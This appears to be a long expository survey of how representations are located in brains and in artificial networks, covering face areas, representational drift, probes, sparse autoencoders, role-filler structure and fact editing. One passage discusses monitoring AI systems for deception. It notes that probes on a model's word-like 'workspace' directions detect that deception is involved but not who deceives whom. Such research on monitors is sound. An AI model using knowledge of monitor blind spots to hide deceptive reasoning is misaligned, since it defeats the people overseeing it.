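Researchers can test more directly whether the brain uses a pattern of activity by changing that activity. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues used implanted electrodes to stimulate the face-selective part of a patient's fusiform gyrus while the patient looked at a doctor. "You just turned into somebody else," he said. His view of other objects changed much less, and pretending to stimulate the area had no effect. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in another patient, who then saw parts of faces on things without faces, such as a box.

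The second finding is especially useful because stimulation added a face to a box, which suggests that later stages use activity there to represent a face. Similarly, when Seyed-Reza Afraz and colleagues stimulated groups of face-selective cells in monkeys in 2006, the monkeys more often judged a noisy image to be a face. Nobody has shown comparable effects for the weaker patterns that Haxby's decoder could read outside the face areas. This is partly because a scattered pattern is much harder to stimulate precisely than a single spot, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that later stages don't use those patterns.

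Evidence from brain injuries supports some separation between recognising faces and recognising other objects. People with *prosopagnosia* struggle to recognise faces but may recognise objects well. After a head injury, a patient known as C.K. could barely recognise objects or read, but he recognised faces normally. Together, these cases form a double dissociation, with the usual limits of such evidence.

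Another patient, P.S., shows why it's risky to equate the ability to recognise faces with the face area. She has severe prosopagnosia, yet her right fusiform face area is intact and responds more to faces than to objects. Her injuries are elsewhere, including an area further back on the right that also responds to faces. Recognising people therefore needs other areas besides the right face area, and anyone who checked a scan of P.S. only for the usual response would have seen no sign of a problem.

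### A map of the mouse brain

Most of these studies looked at a few regions that researchers already suspected were involved. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) tried to sample nearly the whole brain during one task. They belong to the International Brain Laboratory, in which 12 laboratories trained mice in the same way and pooled their recordings.

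Mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and an error brought a burst of noise and a delay. The patch varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. For a block of trials it appeared on one side 80% of the time, and then the favoured side switched without warning. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials. They did better than chance even when the patch was invisible, so they had learned which side was more likely.

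The laboratories recorded from 139 mice with 699 probes covering 279 brain areas. They recorded 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them in 201 regions. The headline figure of 621,733 neurons includes clusters of cells that the software could not separate.

Activity related to an upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, and responses to rewards were also widespread. Fewer regions carried signals about which side the patch was on. These signals appeared first in the classical visual pathway, after about 34 milliseconds in the visual thalamus and 42 in the primary visual cortex. Signals that distinguished left from right built up later, after 100 to 120 milliseconds, in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also reflected the mouse's choice. The choice could be decoded from more regions than the patch's side could, and some of the strongest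 choice signals were in the hindbrain.

How widely the patch's side appears to be represented depends on the method. A decoder could identify the side from activity in many regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. But the patch's side, the mouse's choice and the current block tend to go together, so an observer could guess the side correctly about 81% of the time from a region that reflected only the choice, and about 80% of the time from one that reflected only the block's odds. When Meshulam and colleagues compared trials that differed only in the patch's side, just 0.5% of all neurons distinguished left from right. Even in visual areas, the figure was no more than about 10%, though many visual cells respond only to one part of the scene, which the patch may have missed. A third method, which pooled cells from all the mice and also controlled for choice and block, showed a difference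 in 104 regions.

Signals about the patch are confined to certain regions, and their order gives at least a plausible account of where the information enters and where it goes next. Movement signals are nearly everywhere, so we can't tell from them which regions produce the turn. Some regions may command the movement, while others receive copies of the command or prepare for its consequences. Meshulam and colleagues point to earlier studies in which silencing regions that seemed to accumulate evidence for a decision had little effect on behaviour. Their own map records correlations, so it will be most useful for choosing which regions to silence.

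### Representations that drift

All these studies assume that a representation's location stays the same long enough to be found, but it may change over weeks. In *representational drift*, the cells that respond to something change even though the animal's behaviour and surroundings stay the same.

In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed cells in the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly ran along a familiar track. Many of these are *place cells*, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Only 15% to 25% of the cells active on one day were also active on another. Cells that were active on both days usually fired for the same spot, so an observer could still work out the mouse's position from them.

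Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) found greater drift in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. They recorded from it as mice sniffed the same odours over several weeks. A decoder trained on the first day's responses did little better than chance 32 days later, although about the same proportion of cells still responded to each odour. Presenting an odour every day slowed the drift. An experimenter who had labelled the cells that responded to an odour in the first week and silenced them in the fifth might have found no effect and wrongly concluded that those cells had never represented the odour.

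Behaviour can stay the same while the code changes if the changes don't affect later stages. For example, if a later cell adds up the activity of two others, a shift from (1, 0) to (0, 1) makes no difference to it. This can't explain a drift so thorough that no fixed weighted sum would still work. In that case, either the later stages adjust their connections as the code changes, or the animal doesn't rely on this area for the behaviour.

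Some apparent drift may have other causes. Electrodes shift, and researchers can mistake one cell for another. Animals' movements and alertness also change, and Sadra Sadeh and Claudia Clopath showed in 2022 that such changes can account for part of the drift in visual areas. Not every area drifts, either. Kristopher Jensen and colleagues found in the same year that single cells in rats' motor areas kept a stable relation to well-practised movements for weeks.

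Drift affects fine-grained locations more than coarse ones. The representation of an orange's smell may depend on different cells in May than in April, but they are still cells in the piriform cortex. Researchers who identify the cells that carry a representation therefore have to specify the time, even though the area may stay the same for years.

### Calls to give up localisation

Some neuroscientists now want their field to stop looking for the place of each mental function. In *The tip of the iceberg* (2024), Stephanie Noble and colleagues argue that brain imaging makes activity look misleadingly confined to small, separate areas because most studies scan too few people. Only the strongest effects pass the statistical threshold, and readers assume the rest of the brain is uninvolved. In 2012, for example, Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues scanned three people 100 times each on a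 simple visual task. After averaging all the data, they found responses related to the task in over 95% of the brain.

Noble and colleagues are right that a blank area on a brain map isn't evidence that nothing happens there. Activity in almost any two connected parts of a brain will be correlated to some extent, so with enough data nearly every region will respond to nearly every task. Detecting a response in a region is therefore only weak evidence about what that region does. Their argument is less effective against studies that compare the sizes of responses. The face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to objects, and collecting more data would give a more accurate estimate of that difference without removing it.

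Defenders of specialisation, such as Kanwisher, also rely on evidence from brain injury and stimulation, which large samples of scans don't undermine. If the tissue that responds weakly to faces mattered as much as the tissue that responds strongly, disturbing either should affect face perception about equally. But there is much more evidence that disturbing the strongly responding tissue affects face perception.

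Specialisation may also be a good way to recognise both faces and objects. Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained an artificial network to recognise both without requiring it to process them separately. Removing some parts of the trained network mainly harmed face recognition, while removing others mainly harmed object recognition.

A different criticism concerns the functions rather than the areas. In 2023 Christiana Westlin, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues questioned the assumption that a psychological category such as fear or memory corresponds to one dedicated set of cells. Different sets might produce the same behaviour on different occasions, and the same cells might contribute to several categories. Cells that change roles between tasks and codes that drift are examples. This seems a stronger objection, because collecting more data or stimulating more precisely wouldn't answer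 it. A researcher who finds a reliable location for responding more to faces than to objects may still have no reason to expect one for remembering a grandmother, which can involve her face, her voice and an afternoon at her house.

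## Representations as directions inside artificial networks

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, and its representations stop drifting once training ends. Even so, they first looked for representations in single units, much as neuroscientists had. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early examples. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that early layers of an image-recognition network responded to edges and later ones to more complex patterns. A year later Andrej Karpathy and colleagues reported units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

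Many other units turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ari Morcos and colleagues in which a unit's selectivity was also sometimes a poor predictor of how much the network's performance depended on it. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which changing easily interpreted units did alter a network's behaviour, so single units are sometimes the right place to look for contents. But researchers increasingly looked at combinations of units.

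### One vector for each token and layer

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a *vector*, a list of activations. Each layer then computes an update for every token's vector and adds it to that vector. Attention heads compute part of the update using information from earlier tokens, and small feedforward networks compute the rest. The running total for a token is called its *residual stream*.

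A model with 64 layers and 5,120 activations per vector produces 640 vectors for a ten-token sentence, or about 3.3 million numbers. To say where a particular content is represented among them, we have to specify a layer, a token, and some part of the vector.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, that part of the vector is usually a direction. If a vector h represents n features, the hypothesis says that

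h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a small example. If the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), the vector for *dogs jump* is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

The theoretical argument for the linear representation hypothesis is that directions are a convenient format for networks, which mostly multiply and add. A later unit can recover a feature from its direction with a single weighted sum. The features can still be complicated functions of the input, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

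Some of the best-known evidence came from vectors for single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lies close to *queen*. Their test was too easy because it excluded the three input words from the possible answers. Zhang and McCoy tried similar sums on small networks that copy or reverse sequences. They didn't exclude the inputs, and the right answer still came first 99.2% of the time.

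Whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as the features. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed a representation of the board without being given one. Earlier researchers could read the state of each square from weighted sums of the network's activations once they labelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

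### When the axes are special

A feature that is a direction may or may not line up with a single unit. In some layers, the model's output can be the same either way. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1, and the next layer adds them with weights of 1 and 2, which gives 5. We could change the earlier weights so that the units hold the sum and the difference of the old activations, 4 and 2, and change the later weights to 1.5 and −0.5. The result is still 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 5, and the two versions also give the same result for every other pair of activations.

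A feature that was on the first unit alone is now spread equally over both units. Because the two models behave identically on every input, nothing about how the model works can determine which unit really holds the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such a set of axes a *non-privileged basis*. The feature still has a location relative to the weights, because the later weights have changed to match its new direction.

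Applying an activation function to each unit separately removes this freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns activations of 3 and −1 into 3 and 0. If the units instead held the sum and difference of those activations, 2 and 4, ReLU would leave both unchanged, and converting back would give 3 and −1 rather than 3 and 0. The two versions are no longer equivalent, so the unit axes are special, or *privileged*. In a transformer, the hidden units of the feedforward networks have a privileged basis, but the residual stream in principle does not.

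Training may favour some axes anyway. McCoy and colleagues rescaled the entries of language models' vectors so that a few "rogue dimensions" would not have too much influence on their analysis. This suggests that the axes of a real residual stream are not entirely interchangeable, though it doesn't mean that its units stand for anything recognisable. A privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask which unit holds a feature, but it may still be that no single unit does.

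### Superposition in a toy network

One reason is superposition, in the sense of more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* investigated in 2022 when a network would learn to do this. Since nobody has a list of the features in a real network, the researchers invented some. In one experiment, each input was a list x of 20 numbers, one for each feature. A feature was zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into five activations and then reconstruct it:

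h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. Training minimised the squared errors, weighted so that each feature counted 30% less than the one before.

When the features were rarely zero, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other 15. A version without ReLU did this however sparse the features were. With ReLU, the network stored more than five features once they were sparse enough, though this caused some interference between them. It first did this with the less important features, arranging them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. In a smaller experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when none was sparse, four when each was zero 80% of the time, and all five,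 arranged as a pentagon, when each was zero 90% of the time.

A pair of equally important features shows why sparsity matters. If they share one activation, h = x₁ − x₂, ReLU recovers the first from h and the second from −h, and errors occur only when both are present. If each is present with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3. If the network instead used the activation for one feature and always output the average value of the other, the error would be p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives a lower error when p is less than 4/7, and at p = 0.05 it reduces the error about nineteenfold. Without ReLU, sharing would work badly because the presence of one feature would register as a negative amount of the other.

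Two features that share a line in this way have different locations only if the sign counts. Removing the line removes both.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar networks on 1,000 features. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were either almost fully represented or hardly at all. The amount of superposition also changed with *weight decay*, a training setting that usually discourages large weights. How many features share a space can therefore depend on training settings as well as on the data.

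These experiments prove that training can produce superposition, but they can't show how common it is in language models, where nobody has chosen the features in advance. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. The preferred definition in the 2022 paper is a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a unit to, which is hard to check in networks of the size we have.

### What a probe finds

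To find a particular content, a researcher can train a probe on activation vectors, usually from one layer and one kind of token position, each labelled for that content. For a square on the Othello board, the labels are "empty", "own piece" and "opponent's piece". The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label, and training adjusts the weights so that the correct label tends to get the highest sum. The weights for each label give a direction, and the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples that were not in the training data. Lee and colleagues obtained 192 directions in OthelloGPT's 512-dimensional activation space, one for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares, and the probes were right 99% of the time.

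A probe finds the direction that best reads out a feature, which may differ from the direction along which the network stores it. Suppose one unit holds a feature plus some noise, and a second unit holds only the same noise. The network stores the feature along the first unit's axis, but the best probe subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's to cancel the noise. The probe's direction is therefore (1, −1), although the second unit alone carries no information about the feature.

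A probe can also be accurate only on the kinds of examples it was trained on. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could tell who did what to whom in sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. At the last token, the probes were right 97.5% to 98.9% of the time in three language models when tested on pairs they had been trained on. Probes trained on some pairs and tested on another were right only 28.3% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to their probing setup. Whatever the cause, the accurate probes had not found a direction for "the one who did it" that worked for every pair.

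### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only contents that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without labels. Its input is a large collection of activation vectors from one place in a model. An encoder turns each vector h into a longer list f, whose entries are called *latents*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the vector from them:

f = σ(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

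The function σ keeps the latents from being negative and leaves most of them at zero. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as the list becomes less sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The result is a dictionary of directions, one for each latent, and a record of which latents are active for each vector. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

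In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features, as some researchers had hoped. They argue that a set of true features should be unique and complete, and that its features should be impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

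Larger dictionaries also divide contents differently. In earlier work, one latent for text in base64, which encodes computer data as characters, split into three in a larger autoencoder, including one for letters and one for digits. Leask and colleagues found that latents can merge as well as split. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, it broke a latent for Einstein down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

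The sparsity penalty helps to explain the merging. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A large one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active, and the penalty favours this version. In effect, the large autoencoder redescribes a semi-local code as a local one. The network's activations are the same in both cases, so a latent for "blue square" is evidence about the penalty as much as about the network.

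Zhang and McCoy's results give another reason not to judge a dictionary by its reconstructions, because two dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well and still identify different features. They applied a standard sparse autoencoder to sentence vectors from the model ModernBERT, and it reproduced 98% of the variation. They then tested whether each content they had put into the sentences, such as "actor" as the subject, had a latent that was more active when the content was present. The average score was 73%, where guessing would give 50%. A second autoencoder, which they trained both to reconstruct the vectors and to match these contents, scored almost 100%, and its reconstructions were only slightly worse.

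Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a language model has a true set of features that autoencoders are poor at finding, and suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Some of what autoencoders find may be more stable than single latents. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which individual features varied between training runs, but the *subspaces* they occupied (lower-dimensional regions such as planes) were reproducible. For example, one run might find two directions at right angles, and another might find the two diagonals between them. Nobody could say which pair was correct, but both lie in the same plane.

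### Circles, surfaces and several layers

Some contents seem to need more than one direction. In the 2025 paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. A circle suits a quantity that repeats every seven steps, since moving three days forward is a turn through three-sevenths of the circle.

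A researcher using probes could easily miss that a network represents the days of the week as a circle. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe pointing at Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for every other day. Seven such probes with a threshold of 0.8 would identify every day perfectly, and the researcher might report seven separate features.

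The circular shape doesn't by itself rule out seven separate features, because the toy network also arranged five unrelated features as a pentagon. The order of the days is better evidence. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, counting mirror images as the same, so unrelated features would be unlikely to end up in calendar order by chance. If the model also works out dates by moving around the circle, it makes more sense to say that one two-dimensional feature represents the day.

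Lee and colleagues list other examples, including a helix for numbers and curved surfaces for dates and years. In a small transformer trained to multiply, the representations of the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism. A digit's position depends on whether it is even or odd and on its remainder when divided by five. In such cases, the vehicle of the content "seven" is a point on a shape, and the direction from the centre to that point does not capture how seven relates to the other digits.

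Contents can also extend over several layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and what it writes stays there until another layer changes it. Separate autoencoders for each layer may therefore find the same feature many times, and a feature that several layers build together may not be clear in any one of them. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced *crosscoders* in 2024 to deal with both problems. A crosscoder computes a single set of latents from several layers and reconstructs the activations of all those layers from it, so each latent has a direction for every layer.

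Content can also move between tokens. Zhang and McCoy gave language models a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by a passive version with the linguist missing. They then replaced single vectors with ones from a sentence about an actor. In early layers, replacing the subject's vector changed the answer, but in late layers they had to replace the last token's vector.

### Roles and fillers

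The sum in the linear representation hypothesis doesn't depend on order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. This is an example of the binding problem. A model could solve it by using separate, unrelated directions for cats as subject and cats as object, but it would need a great many. One experiment by McCoy and colleagues used lists of three to five words chosen from 300 nouns. If each position is defined by its distance from both ends of the list, there are 12 possible positions, so a model would need 3,600 separate directions to cover every noun in every position. Smolensky's method of multiplying fillers (here, nouns) by roles (positions) needs only 312 vectors, 300 for the nouns and 12 for the positions.

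McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks arrive at this solution by themselves. They chose the fillers and roles for a task and then fitted the formula

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

to the network's activations. The symbol ⊗ stands for Smolensky's multiplication of a filler's vector f by a role's vector r. Finally, they replaced the activations with the formula's output and checked whether the right answer still came out.

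The first tests used small networks that copied or rearranged lists of letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the formula's output led to the right answer at least 97% of the time on average for every type of network and task. Later tests applied the method to seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, assuming that the vector for a full stop summarizes the sentence before it. A separate network, trained to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, recovered simple subject-verb-object sentences perfectly from both the real vectors and the formula's. For more complex sentences, it did better with the formula's vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's.

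McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors are noisy versions of an exact symbolic structure. A less interesting explanation is that the formula receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore details that the model's own vector has partly lost.

A stronger test used no separate network. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code and turning active sentences into passive ones. At every layer, they used the formula to replace the model's vectors for the part of the input that varied, then let the model answer. On every task, the model's average accuracy with the formula was within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy. The formula worked best when the roles were designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and when each vector represented its own token and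 all earlier ones.

The formula could still have been fitting a separate direction for each pair of filler and role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left out some pairs, such as the letter C in third position, when fitting it. In nearly all the networks, the formula still worked better than chance for inputs containing several of the missing pairs, although it did not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This success would be hard to explain if every pair had its own unrelated direction.

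They also edited the structure, such as by moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average. Editing only a word's own token usually worked almost as well for changing the word, but much less well for moving it to a new role. A word's identity therefore seems to be fairly local to its token, while its place in the structure seems to be spread over several tokens.

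Lee and colleagues found a similar structure behind the 192 directions for the Othello board. They replaced these with a vector for each of the 64 squares, a vector for each of the three labels, and a rule for combining them. This version was also 99% accurate, with about 58% as many adjustable numbers. A general-purpose compression to roughly the same size was only 85% accurate. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, since about 60% of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to neighbouring squares. The result shows that the directions can be factored this way, but Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT itself works with separate squares and labels.

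In the role-and-filler account, a representation is still a sum, but each term is a filler paired with a role. Each pair still has a direction that a probe can find, but the directions are no longer independent. Zhang and McCoy used a single fitted formula to construct probes for the subject, verb and object, and these were about as accurate as probes trained separately.

A filler without its role, however, no longer has a single direction. In the earlier four-unit example, the pattern for Ann as thanker is (2, 2, 1, 1) and as the person thanked is (2, −2, 1, −1). These patterns are perpendicular, so a reading taken along one gives zero for the other. The plane that contains both represents Ann in general.

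### Roles outside the "workspace"

This matters for monitoring AI systems because, as Dawlah and colleagues point out, a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model, with only the roles reversed. They looked for role information in a part of the residual stream that Wes Gurnee and colleagues called a *workspace* in 2026. Each direction in the workspace corresponds to a word, and increasing the activation along it makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word. The table shows how accurately probes identified who did what from the 16 most relevant of these directions and from other parts of the stream. The ranges cover three models.

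| Part of the residual stream | Accuracy at the last token |
|---|---|
| All of it | 97.5–98.9% |
| All except the 16 word directions | 94.9–98.4% |
| A random subspace of the same size | 58.9–64.3% |
| The 16 word directions | 57.3–58.7% |

Someone who read only the words in the workspace would probably see that deception was involved but not who was deceiving whom. Yet in Gemma 3 27B, removing the ten most active word directions at a person's token reduced the model's accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74% and affected a comparison task much less. In the other two models, removing these directions caused no damage specific to roles. So at least one model seems to need this part of the stream to keep track of roles, even though probes can hardly read the roles from it.

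### What a direction locates

A direction, a layer and a token position can specify precisely where a network represents something, for example "this direction, at layer 20, on the last token". Anyone with a copy of the model can measure the activation along that direction and get the same number. The direction may involve all 5,120 units in the layer, each of which also contributes to many other directions. A representation can therefore be distributed over units and still have a definite location in activation space.

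The direction found for a feature depends on the method used to find it. It could be the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, the direction a probe uses, or the direction to which the model's output is most sensitive. The example with the noisy units shows how the first two can differ. Dawlah and colleagues tried the first and third methods for roles. At the end of the sentence, the difference between averages changed a good deal when they refitted it on resampled data, with an average similarity between 0.58 and 0.68, where 1 means identical. The direction to which the answer was most sensitive was much more stable, at 0.97 or above. If the methods give different directions, "the direction for this feature" may not refer to a single direction.

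Finding a direction in activation space also locates only a temporary state. A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, and the direction that becomes active when someone asks a question doesn't show which weights produced it.

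## Testing locations in artificial networks by intervention

Probes and autoencoders find directions that show what an observer can read from a network's activations. To find out what the network itself uses, researchers change its activations or weights and see what happens to the output. In an artificial network, they can make these changes exactly and repeat a run as often as they like with everything else unchanged.

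### Copying a state from one run to another

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input that leads to a different answer. The researcher then repeats the second run, replacing the activations at one location with those saved from the first. If the answer moves towards the first run's answer, the copied activations contained something that later parts of the model use.

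Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this called *causal tracing* to ask where a language model stores facts. The first run has a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The second has the same prompt, but with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. The third keeps the noise but restores one vector, at one layer and one token, to its value from the first run. The effect of that vector is

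effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so restoring a state could raise it substantially.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors in the last layers, on the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer from them.

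The earlier site seemed to depend on the feedforward layers. Restoring their output on the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then froze the feedforward layers at their noisy values, so that a restored vector could not act through them. Restored vectors then lost their effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher ones. Freezing attention produced no such difference. They concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

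Restoring a state and damaging it can give conflicting results about whether it matters. Suppose two states both hold the answer and a later layer needs only one of them. Restoring either in the noisy run brings the answer back, but damaging just one in the normal run changes nothing. If the later layer needs both, restoring only one does nothing, but damaging one destroys the answer. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output.

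### Rewriting a fact

Tracing locates passing states, but a stored fact must be in the weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change individual facts by editing one feedforward layer, with a method called ROME. It treats the layer's second set of weights as a memory of the kind that Kohonen described, in which a pattern for the subject (the key k) retrieves a pattern for what the model knows about it (the value v). If the other keys are spread evenly in all directions, the edit is

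new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For example, the first cue in the two-memory network from earlier, (½, ½, ½, ½), retrieves (1, 1). To make it retrieve (1, −1) instead, we need to change the output by (0, −2), so the formula subtracts 1 from every weight to the second output, changing those weights from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (−1, 0, −1, 0). The first cue now gives (1, −1), and the second cue still gives the same output. Real keys are not evenly spread, so ROME also estimates from Wikipedia text which directions other keys use, and disturbs those less.

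After such edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for nearly all of 7,500 test facts and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. The correct answer was still more probable for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. But each change worked in only one direction, as did the edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Edits worked best on the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, the locations tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. But they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one layer is weak evidence that the fact was already in that layer.

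### Editing where the fact is not

To test the link between tracing and editing, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, already produced correctly. For each fact, they measured both the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at a range of layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that researchers usually edited.

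If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in success each factor explained.

| Factor | Variation in edit success explained |
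|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

The average edit achieved over 96% of the greatest possible change at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explains is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the conclusion held when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used another model, another dataset and another localisation method.

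They also tried goals other than inserting a new fact, such as erasing the old one or strengthening it. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained, even though knowing where a fact is should help with erasing it. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely copies tracing itself.

Their explanation was that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so if five layers each contribute a little towards "Seattle", a large contribution towards "Paris" from any one layer can outweigh them all.

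An example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, fits this account. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", "South", for South Africa, became its leading candidate only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the model gave the new answer, "Germany", but arrived at it differently, with "Germany" leading from layer 24.

This complicates the test of use proposed at the start, which was to change what a part stands for and see whether behaviour changes to match. Behaviour can change to match even if the part had nothing to do with the content before the intervention. The test is more convincing when the researcher puts the part into a state it normally takes for some other content, as patching does, than when an optimiser constructs a new state or new weights to force an answer.

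### What later work found

Tracing still gives similar results when researchers average over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early-to-middle site on the subject's last token in models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Some researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced facts in Gemma-2-2B and edited layers 3 to 10, and *Moir* (2026) selects the seven adjacent layers with the largest total effect.

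The traced location of a fact can depend on how the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". They picked these prompts by hand, so it is unclear how typical the prompts are, and the third asks for a slightly different fact. Still, if the fact were stored in one place in the weights, rewording the prompt shouldn't shift its traced location by eight layers.

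The best layer to edit seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets in three models, trying every layer. Using one fixed layer for all the facts in a dataset was usually almost as good as using each fact's own best layer. The gaps were largest on a dataset of biographies, where edits to GPT-2 XL were 89.0% accurate with each fact's best layer, 82.6% with the best fixed layer, and 68.9% with the layer that tracing selected. Tracing can also point to layers that are risky to change. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that editing the low layers it identified in two Llama models significantly damaged their general abilities.

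The problem extends beyond facts. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) revisits an earlier claim that truthfulness depends on a few attention heads. Researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 heads, then shifted those heads' activations to make the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure worked much less well on random heads, which looked like good evidence for the claim.

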